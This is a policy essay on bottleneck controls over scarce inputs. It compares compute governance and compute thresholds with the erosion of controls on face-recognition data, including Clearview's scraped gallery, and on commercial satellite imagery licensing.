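# How Data Bottlenecks on Dangerous Capabilities Dissolved, and What That Implies for Compute Governance

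## Controlling a capability through a scarce input

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it added further restrictions a year later. The rules also cover equipment for making such chips, notably the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). These machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML makes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML cannot expect a second supplier soon.

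A bottleneck control limits a capability by restricting one scarce input that the capability needs. The method is older than AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates particular chemicals and precursors that people could use to make weapons, and governments restrict the sale of nuclear material for similar reasons. Most capabilities need several inputs. If one is hard to get and only a few suppliers have it, a government with power over those suppliers can control the capability without restricting the other inputs. Monitoring a few factories is much easier than monitoring everyone who might misuse their products.

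Control over an input lasts only until someone finds a way around it. Suppliers outside the government's reach may offer a comparable product, which trade officials call foreign availability. Someone may also copy the input, find a substitute, or learn to manage with less of it. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips even without EUV machines, though with a significant loss of efficiency. In that case, controlling the machines would make advanced chips more expensive without putting them out of reach, which can still be valuable to the government that imposes the control.

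### What it means for a control to dissolve

When people say that an old control dissolved, they may mean that many more people gained the capability, that the government lifted the legal control, or that the control remained law but no longer restricted anyone.

A control may end, its input may become plentiful, or the capability may spread, and one often happens without the others. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues record in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The revocation did not make AI chips easier to get. The rule ended because the government changed, so its end is not evidence about whether computation was a good thing to regulate. By contrast, the US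 government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, as Sastry and colleagues note. A capability can also spread while a control works as intended, if officials grant licences freely.

"No longer bound anyone" also needs qualifying, because a rule can still bind people other than its intended targets. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against sharing information about AI would hold back domestic and law-abiding people while foreigners and criminals carried on. Erosion is the process by which a bottleneck control stops constraining the capability, whether or not the rule stays on the books. A statute that its intended targets have no need to break is a clear case, while the repeal of the Biden order was not erosion in this sense.

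### The inputs to AI

AI has three technical inputs. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, written as code, that turn the data into a model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Skilled people have to bring the three together, so some lists add talent as a fourth. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which its developer can store as a file.

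Compute governance uses chips, data centres and measured computation to govern AI. In the standard case for it, Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Microsoft's Iowa site, of the type used for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. By one estimate, only around 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023.

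Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the chip. Chips are rival goods as well, since capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are non-rival because anyone can copy a file without the holder losing it. Once a paper or dataset is online, taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues adopt the term "copy problem" for this.

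The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Talent is the hardest input to quantify, since measures such as citation counts are weak evidence of what a researcher could build.

Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML's machines. When the paper came out in February 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

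Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any. These ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and they concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-hungry branch of AI, biases the analysis towards finding compute important. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the report.

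The four properties are not equally secure. People will always be able to count chips and lock them up, but detectability depends on how many chips a project needs, and a project that needs few is hard to notice. Heim and colleagues accept this, and give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its developers trained it with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues say the market's present concentration could change, and Ansari thinks the period in which it makes hardware controls practical is already narrowing.

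### The case for governing data

Not everyone accepts that data is a poor lever. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that it is a neglected one. Limits on compute restrict resources without touching what a model learns, and tests of a finished model come after it has learned it. Removing dangerous material from the training data would deal with the cause. They put forward five main measures:

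- producers of dangerous data would plant "canary tokens" in it, unique markers that reveal whether a developer has trained on it;
- developers would have to filter harmful content out of their training sets;
- above a certain threshold, developers and data vendors would have to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator;
- both would have to secure their datasets, and the programs that generate artificial data, against theft;
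- vendors would have to check who their customers are and tell the government.

Hausenloy and colleagues also point to scarcity. Developers need more data as they add compute, and by the estimates they cite, suitable public data will run out between 2026 and 2032. Whoever holds the remaining data would then be a natural point of control.

This is a serious proposal, but its two halves concern different data. Good text in bulk, which helps make models more capable in general, may run short. But a small specialised collection may be enough to teach a model something dangerous, and one leaked copy would supply it, however much text exists overall. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, describing data as non-rival, often non-excludable, easy to replicate and increasingly open to synthesis. They expect that artificial data, which a developer can generate in private, could in the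 long run bypass the supply chain they want to regulate. Most of their measures would work on companies that already intend to comply. That has some value, since such companies build many of the strongest models, but it does not make data a bottleneck in the way that ASML's machines are.

Compute governance also has a weakness, because nobody yet has a reliable way to monitor what the owner of a data centre does with it once it is running.

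### Forms of compute governance

Export licensing is the most direct form of this kind of control. The US rules of 2022 and 2023 define restricted chips by their performance, and a company needs the government's permission to send one to a restricted destination. The difficulty starts after the sale, when officials would need to know who ended up with the chips and whether a buyer in a third country passed them on. They would also need to know whether the restricted party had instead rented equivalent computing power from a cloud company or connected a larger number of weaker chips. Ansari observes that the controls themselves don't give officials this information. Heim and colleagues discuss a more targeted version, in which exporters could sell chips able to form fast connections with only a small number of others, too few for a leading model, but nobody makes such chips yet.

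A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use the threshold as a filter to pick out models for further scrutiny, not as an end in itself. Their reasons for choosing training compute are largely practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, others can verify it afterwards, and because computation on this scale costs millions of dollars, universities and small companies fall below the threshold. Because a threshold measures compute rather than rationing it, it can fail even while chips remain just as scarce. This happens if training compute stops tracking danger, for instance because better methods, known as algorithmic progress, let developers reach the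 same performance with less computation.

The Biden order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American policy. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that used the same threshold, but the state later adopted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the same figure for the newer laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

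| Measure | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
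| US executive order of 2026 | No compute figure | Voluntary |

In Europe, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission also expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing such a model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents and access to the model, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reports that a package of amendments this year postponed many of the Act's other deadlines but did not change these duties.

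The American state laws mainly require disclosure. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) sets out the dates for all three states and identifies the Illinois audits as the main exception. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. This matters more as developers put more computation into those later stages. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

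The federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. Under this year's executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their abilities in cyberattack and defence (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). The state thresholds may not last either, because a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If it passed, the thresholds would be repealed, as the Biden order was.

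The third form is monitoring data centres, which the other two depend on. Ansari points out that the threshold rules in the EU AI Act and the Biden order relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software trained to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to fool it. Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, but a customer could then split the work among several providers. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large site but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. The most informative tool would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chip already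 has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips carry them.

### Physical and informational inputs

The case for controlling compute rests on chips being physical objects. Photographs of faces, genetic sequences and cipher designs are all information, which people could copy at almost no cost despite attempts to restrict it. If that alone explains why those controls eroded, chips should be easier to control. Governments have restricted physical inputs before, including the fast computers of the 1990s, so this explanation can be tested. If it is right, the limits on computers should have held up much better than the limits on ciphers. If they did not, the protection for AI chips has to come from something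 less permanent than their being physical, such as a supplier that nobody can replace or a need for so many chips that nobody can hide them.

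## Face databases: the data was collected again from the open web

Face recognition software needs two collections of photographs to identify a stranger. Developers train it on one, so that it learns how faces differ, and users search the other for a match. Around 2010 only governments and the largest internet companies had either collection on a useful scale. This worked like a bottleneck control, though nobody had planned it as one, because a company without the photographs could not offer the search. By 2020 a start-up called Clearview AI was selling face searches to police across the United States. It had gathered its photographs from public web pages, so it did not need passport records.

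### How a face search works

The software first detects the face in a picture and crops the picture around it. Many systems then straighten the face. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how Facebook's system of the same name located the eyes, nose and mouth, then used a three-dimensional model of a head to turn the face towards the front. Next, a neural network converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that acts as a set of coordinates. The software compares two pictures by measuring the distance between their vectors. If the distance is small enough, the pictures probably show the same person.

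Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a Google network on this distance directly. They used pictures in threes: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing f(x) for the vector of picture x, they adjusted the network so that, as often as possible,

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

In words, the squared distance from the anchor to the other picture of the same person had to be at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance from the anchor to the picture of a stranger. These squared distances run from 0 to 4, and in the paper's sample pairs, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly told apart pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. Each face took up only 128 bytes.

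A network trained this way also works on people who were not in its training data, so the training pictures can be of anyone, as long as somebody has marked which ones show the same person. But the gallery, which is the collection that users search, has to contain the person they want to find, along with a name or something that leads to one, though one clear picture of that person can be enough.

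Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two pictures. If software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a thousand, a search through a million people would produce about a thousand wrong matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains the resulting trade-off. A strict cut-off for declaring a match gives few false alarms but misses more people who are in the gallery, and a loose one does the reverse. Detectives can do without a cut-off because they can review the closest fifty candidates by eye, but an automatic boarding gate needs one.

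### Who held the pictures

Governments had the best face databases, because passport, driving licence and police photographs come with names attached and most show a posed, evenly lit face. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the FBI could request searches of more than 411 million photographs, including visa photographs and licence photographs from some states. The big platforms had far more pictures, but of worse quality. Facebook put its total at over 250 billion in 2013, and its users had tagged many of their friends by name.

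Taigman and colleagues at Facebook soon showed how useful such a collection was for training. They trained DeepFace on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people. It scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public test in which software decides whether two web photographs show the same person. People score 97.53% on cropped versions of the same pictures. When the researchers kept all 4,030 people but only a tenth of the photographs, the error rate on their own Facebook test set rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. Computing power was much less of an obstacle, since the full training run took three days. A year later FaceNet, trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people, reached 99.63% on LFW.

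Taigman and colleagues wrote that the gap between human and machine performance had served as a "buffer" against the social implications of face recognition, and the system in their paper closed most of that gap.

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a face search and withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways as well as good ones. That restraint was effective only as long as nobody else assembled a comparable gallery of faces, and Google couldn't stop another company from collecting photos from the same public web pages.

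### Training data became public first

The advantage in training data lasted about a year. In 2015 Omkar Parkhi and colleagues at Oxford used search engines to collect 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, and their network scored 98.95% on LFW, well above DeepFace. Researchers in Hong Kong used only about 290,000 photographs to train a system that Schroff and colleagues credit with 99.47%. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, roughly 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and the University of Washington released MegaFace, with 4.7 million Flickr photographs of 672,000 people. After that a developer could download a training set larger than Facebook's had been in 2014.

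Scores on LFW overstated how well all of these systems worked. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, call LFW an easy task. They ran a NIST test much closer to what police do, searching police mugshots against galleries of up to 12 million people. They also exactly repeated a test from a 2014 NIST report, so the best software of October 2013 can be compared directly with that of June 2018.

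| Searches of 1.6 million people | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person missed, with false alarms held to 1 search in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Misses on the top-20 measure fell by a factor of about 20 in five years. The leading developer had cut its misses by only about 30% between 2010 and 2013. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to deep neural networks, which replaced older methods across the industry. NIST tests sealed software, so it cannot separate the benefit of better networks from that of bigger training sets. The capability had also spread widely, with at least 28 developers now beating the best algorithm of 2013. The weakest algorithms still failed in more than half of searches.

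In the 2018 figures for the gallery of 12 million, the best algorithm ranked the right person first in all but 0.19% of searches when the gallery held several pictures of each person. But when false alarms were limited to one search in a thousand, even the best algorithm had a miss rate above 10%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC at the same false-alarm limit. This is a large improvement, but the galleries may differ, so an exact ratio could be misleading.

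This year's results support the same conclusion. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor announcing its own ranking, reports that it placed first in NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors in matching faces at borders than its 2025 entry did. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) finds that the differences between vendors are narrowing, which is better evidence that the capability is spreading. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the search rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). It is hard to see how a newcomer could do that if only states and platforms still had good training data.

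Matches are still not reliable in every setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in a thousand in good conditions, but describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In one of NIST's examples, an algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. Part of that gap may come from the gallery, which held over three times as many East Asian women as women from Eastern Europe, though another algorithm kept every group's rate within a factor of three on the same pictures.

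### Withdrawing a dataset did not bring it back

In April 2019, after an investigation by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, Microsoft took down its face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. Duke University's researchers took down DukeMTMC, a collection of campus surveillance video that others used to train software to follow people from camera to camera. Two years later, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan checked what had become of the two datasets by reading 946 papers that cited either of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), or something derived from one of the three.

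In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times. If the sample is representative, the full totals for that year were roughly 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. The counts also leave out companies and police forces that publish nothing. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by the same group, reported at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after it was taken down, many of them at leading conferences.

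Complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M remained on file-sharing sites. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original Duke videos, so in a narrow sense that withdrawal succeeded. But two derived datasets still contained images from the videos, and most researchers had been using those datasets anyway.

Peng and colleagues also found 21 online repositories offering networks already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which were still available when they checked. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the repositories licensed their networks for commercial use. Somebody who downloads such a network gets most of the benefit of the photographs without having the photographs themselves. This kind of copying matters much more for large AI models.

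These withdrawals were weak, and firmer ones might have worked better. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and neither group put a clear notice on its dataset's page telling people to stop using the data. Conferences could have refused papers that used it, but that would have affected academics who want to publish, and they are probably not the users who caused the most concern.

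Developers may also come to need fewer real photographs for training. In 2023 Minchul Kim and colleagues built DCFace, a generator that produces many pictures of each of thousands of people who do not exist. A recognition network trained on half a million of these pictures averaged about 90% on five standard tests, compared with about 95% for one trained on a similar number of real pictures. Vec2Face, which Haiyu Wu and colleagues published in 2024, raised the synthetic average to 93.5%, but with 15 million pictures. Both generators learned from photographs scraped from the web, so their output is another derivative of the kind Peng and colleagues were counting. Synthetic faces also can't serve as a gallery, which has to contain real people.

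### Collecting the gallery again

The gallery took longer to re-create than the training data. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017, and few people outside police departments had heard of it until the *New York Times* described it in January 2020. By then it had about 3 billion pictures. Its software downloaded photographs from public pages on social networks, news sites and elsewhere, computed a vector for each face and stored it with the page's address. An officer who uploaded a picture got back similar faces and links to where they appeared. Clearview didn't need a list of names, because the linked page often named the person.

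PimEyes, which also dates from 2017, lets the general public search the open web by face. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to a pair of camera glasses and used it to identify strangers they passed.

These companies were founded about six years after Google decided to withhold face search, and they did not need a leak from any official archive. Re-collection of this kind makes data harder to control. Better security at the passport office would not have stopped Clearview, because it was building a substitute from other pictures of the same people rather than copying the controlled collection. People also could not keep themselves out just by posting nothing, since a friend or a local newspaper might post a picture of them. DNA databases have a similar problem, because a relative's sample can identify someone who never gave one.

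A government with a licence photograph of nearly every adult can still find people who have no pictures online, and it can be surer of a person's name than someone searching a database built from the open web. But states and a few platforms are no longer the only ones who can search for a stranger's face among a large share of the population.

Face databases have grown since. Vlačihová's article on Clearview and PimEyes is titled *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"). At FaceNet's 128 bytes per face, the vectors for that many faces would take up less than eight terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

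### What the law changed

American law has mostly changed who may buy access to Clearview's database. In 2022 Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to deny access to Illinois state and local government, including police. A separate class action ended in 2025 with an unusual settlement that gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a claim to 23% of the company's value instead of a fixed sum, so their compensation is worth more if Clearview does well.

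Public agencies can still buy Clearview. *clearview*, a July 2026 post by Cushing and Masnick about a leaked list of Immigration and Customs Enforcement's surveillance tools, notes that the agency pays for it. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) describes agency records showing that the Bureau of Indian Affairs used it for months before publishing a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. The product is also expanding beyond identification. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports on a tool that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates.

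European regulators targeted the collection itself. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total. The company has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. Vlačihová concludes that Europe's data protection law is so far doing badly in this test. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. This rule targets re-collection most directly, but it is also hard to enforce against a company whose servers, staff and customers are outside the EU.

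The rules work much better on those whom regulators can reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's own police in 2021 for using Clearview. Later that year Facebook, facing lawsuits and regulators, announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook had perhaps the best-labelled collection in the world and gave up the capability, while Clearview, which had scraped Facebook's pages, kept expanding. Judging by these cases, the law has limited lawful users far more than the capability itself. Those limits still give some protection to people whom stores or the Swedish police could otherwise look up in Clearview's database.

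Britain's case could change the balance a little. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' pictures. A tribunal sided with Clearview. The ICO won its appeal in October 2025, and Clearview received permission that December to appeal that ruling, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the Upper Tribunal returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and notice were justified, so the outcome remains open more than four years after the fine.

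In October 2026 Clearview was arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company has an obvious interest in making the order sound drastic. If it is right, deletion threatens it in a way that fines have not, because a scraped gallery is expensive to keep current and has an identifiable owner. But the photographs would still be on the web pages where Clearview found them, and a successor could collect them again with better software than Clearview had in 2017.

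## Satellite imagery: foreign suppliers overtook the licensing limits

Clearview got around the scarcity of face photographs by collecting its own from the web, but photographing a closed military base requires a satellite. For decades only a few governments had sharp images of other countries. When American companies entered the business in the 1990s, the US government used licences to limit what they could sell. Those limits became much less effective as companies elsewhere began selling comparable pictures. Under licensing rules in force since 2020, officials are supposed to regulate an American satellite lightly if a foreign one can match it. In 2026, during a war with Iran, the government instead kept pictures off the market by asking companies that depend on its contracts to withhold them.

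### Ground resolution

Engineers usually state the sharpness of a satellite picture as the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills less than a tenth of one pixel in a 10 m picture, about eight pixels at 1 m, and about ninety at 0.3 m.

The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 m, so they show runways, burnt fields, smoke and large ships, but not cars. This is enough for some investigations. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Bloomberg and others used images from Copernicus, the European programme that includes Sentinel-2, to show tankers probably loading at Iran's main oil terminal.

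At a resolution of 1 m, aircraft, trucks and single buildings become visible. The American satellite Ikonos, launched in 1999, took pictures this sharp, which Nieman Reports described as good enough for ordinary readers to identify many types of military operation. At 0.3 m, close to the sharpest that companies commonly sell, an analyst can find a hole in a roof. A person seen from above takes up only a pixel or two, so analysts can estimate the size of a crowd but can't recognise anyone in it. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) relays an example from Joseph Clark of *The Economist* of people crowding around aid distribution points in Gaza, who would be a blur in the free images.

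Sharpness is expensive for a physical reason. The smallest detail *d* that a telescope can separate on the ground is roughly

d ≈ 1.22 × λ × h / D

where λ is the wavelength of light, *h* the satellite's height and *D* the width of the telescope's mirror. From 500 km up, in green light, a mirror 3 cm wide can separate details 10 m apart. For 1 m the mirror has to be about 30 cm wide, and for 0.3 m about a full metre. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the only countries that could regularly build telescopes of that size and put them into orbit.

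Satellites have become cheaper to build and launch since then. *More to See and More to Hide* (Wilson, 2021) describes manufacturers building smaller satellites on assembly lines, rockets that carry dozens at a time, and a large fall in launch prices. Many more countries and companies could now afford a large satellite. The optics have not changed, so a metre-wide mirror still won't fit into a satellite the size of a shoebox, but a fleet of small satellites could photograph the same place every day at lower sharpness.

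### Licences, caps and shutter control

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires private American operators of imaging satellites to hold a licence from NOAA, the Department of Commerce's ocean and weather agency. No private imaging satellites existed when Congress passed the act, so officials could attach conditions to licences before the industry had anything to sell.

Some licence conditions capped image resolution. For ordinary cameras the limit was half a metre until 2014, when the department relaxed it to a quarter of a metre. A licence also allowed the government to order a company to stop taking or releasing pictures of an area. Officials call this a limited-operations directive, while most others call it shutter control. CJR explains that such an order is largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a satellite operator rather than a news publisher.

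The government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution, and the Pentagon bought all of its available time. Because there was a single seller, the purchase kept the pictures from everyone else without a legal order.

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which introduced the present rules, concedes that the old conditions largely protected national security at first, because American companies were often the only source. It then describes how that changed: in 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, other countries had launched or planned more than 250 further systems since 2006, and more than 40 of those countries had imaging satellites of some kind.

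These counts include satellites that had not been launched yet, and many of the others probably did not take very sharp images. NOAA's comparison of radar imagery is better evidence. American companies could not take radar images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24 m.

NOAA also argues that strict licences encouraged some operators to set up abroad, and so helped create the foreign competition that made the limits ineffective. Makers of encryption software made much the same complaint in the 1990s. The argument is plausible, but NOAA qualifies it with "arguably" and names no company that left. NOAA is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, and the companies the department consulted all wanted looser rules.

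### Images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the 1997 defence authorisation act, sets a separate limit for one country, Israel. Agencies may license satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than images already available from commercial sources. The limit depends on what the market offers, so applying it requires checking what is available.

For years the official resolution limit was 2 m. In July 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) changed it to 0.4 m, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area. The limit depended on whether non-US sources offered such images "readily and consistently" and in sufficient quantity. Reviewers examined samples and found that sellers were advertising their resolutions accurately. Customers could buy the images from foreign operators and from both foreign and US resellers. Very few foreign companies offered,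 or would soon offer, images sharper than 0.4 m, and the department judged that supply too unreliable to count.

The finding probably came years late, because Airbus had been selling images of about half a metre from its Pléiades satellites since 2012. The old limit held back American companies and the researchers who relied on them, while anyone willing to buy from Europe could get images four times as fine. A limit tied to foreign supply stays current only if officials check that supply regularly. The department has since promised to do so, and it invites the public to submit evidence of sharper images.

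### The three tiers

The first draft of the 2020 rules, published in 2019, sorted satellites by how much danger their images could pose. Companies objected that this would put almost every commercial system in the high-risk category. NOAA then adopted a proposal from several of these companies and its own advisory committee to sort satellites by whether anyone else could supply the same data.

| | Who else can supply comparable data | Must obey shutter control | Other conditions |
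|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | No | Only those the law requires |
| Tier 2 | Other US licensees only | Yes | Consent and notice before taking detailed pictures of objects in orbit |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Yes | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

Pictures from a Tier 1 satellite may be just as useful to an enemy as those from a Tier 3 satellite. NOAA doesn't restrict the Tier 1 satellite because the enemy could buy from someone else, so a restriction would achieve little. When a foreign competitor catches up with a Tier 2 satellite, officials may move that satellite to Tier 1 and release its owner from shutter control. Most bottleneck controls remain in force after they have stopped working, but this one gives officials a procedure for noticing when it is becoming less effective and responding.

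A weakness of the test is that it counts every foreign supplier alike. A French company might turn away the same customers that an American one would, but its images would still count as available from outside US licensing, even though the US and French governments could have restricted them together. NOAA has no authority over French satellites, as it would presumably reply, but allied governments could still agree on shared limits. The Departments of Defense and State can object to a tier if they think the comparison misses something.

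The temporary conditions in Tier 3 also expire. They last one year, normally counted from when the satellite starts operating. The department that wanted them can get two one-year extensions if it proves they are needed. After three years they lapse unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State asks for more time, and neither may delegate that request. NOAA describes the three years as time for the government to adapt its operations to being seen, which it would have to do anyway once foreign companies caught up.

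Automatic expiry shifts the burden from companies to the government. Under the old rules, a condition stayed in place until a company persuaded the government to remove it. Now it expires unless officials act. This suits a field where foreign suppliers improve quickly, but it would be a poor design for a capability that stays dangerous and that nobody else can match, because a busy department could let a useful control lapse.

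The first temporary conditions reached their time limit on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them from its licences. Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* reports that 23 companies had held Tier 3 licences earlier that year. For some types of imaging, companies could now photograph and sell images of more than 99% of the Earth's surface. The biggest change was that NOAA ended all temporary conditions on X-band synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from the echoes of microwave pulses and so works at night and through cloud. Umbra, an American operator, had been allowed to sell radar data with a resolution better than 25 cm only to the US government. Within weeks of the change, it was advertising images at 16 cm.

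The Tier 3 conditions that ended in July 2023 expired on schedule rather than because of foreign competition, since Tier 3 by definition covers satellites that nobody can match. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the conditions. That could mean the department had adapted, expected rivals soon, or thought the case was not worth a cabinet secretary's time.

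### The restrictions of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Journalists relied heavily on pictures from Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land every day. News organisations used satellite images to show that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where about 175 people died. They also published images of damage to American bases.

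On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On 4 April the company emailed customers that it would withhold all images taken since 9 March until the conflict ended, except those it chose to release case by case (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). It said in the email that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily".

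But Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying controls it had long reserved the right to use, such as limits on who could buy pictures of places where American forces were operating. The two statements are hard to reconcile if the request went to every provider. Officials may have seen no need to ask a company that was already doing what they wanted. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that both companies have extensive contracts with the federal government, including its military and intelligence agencies.

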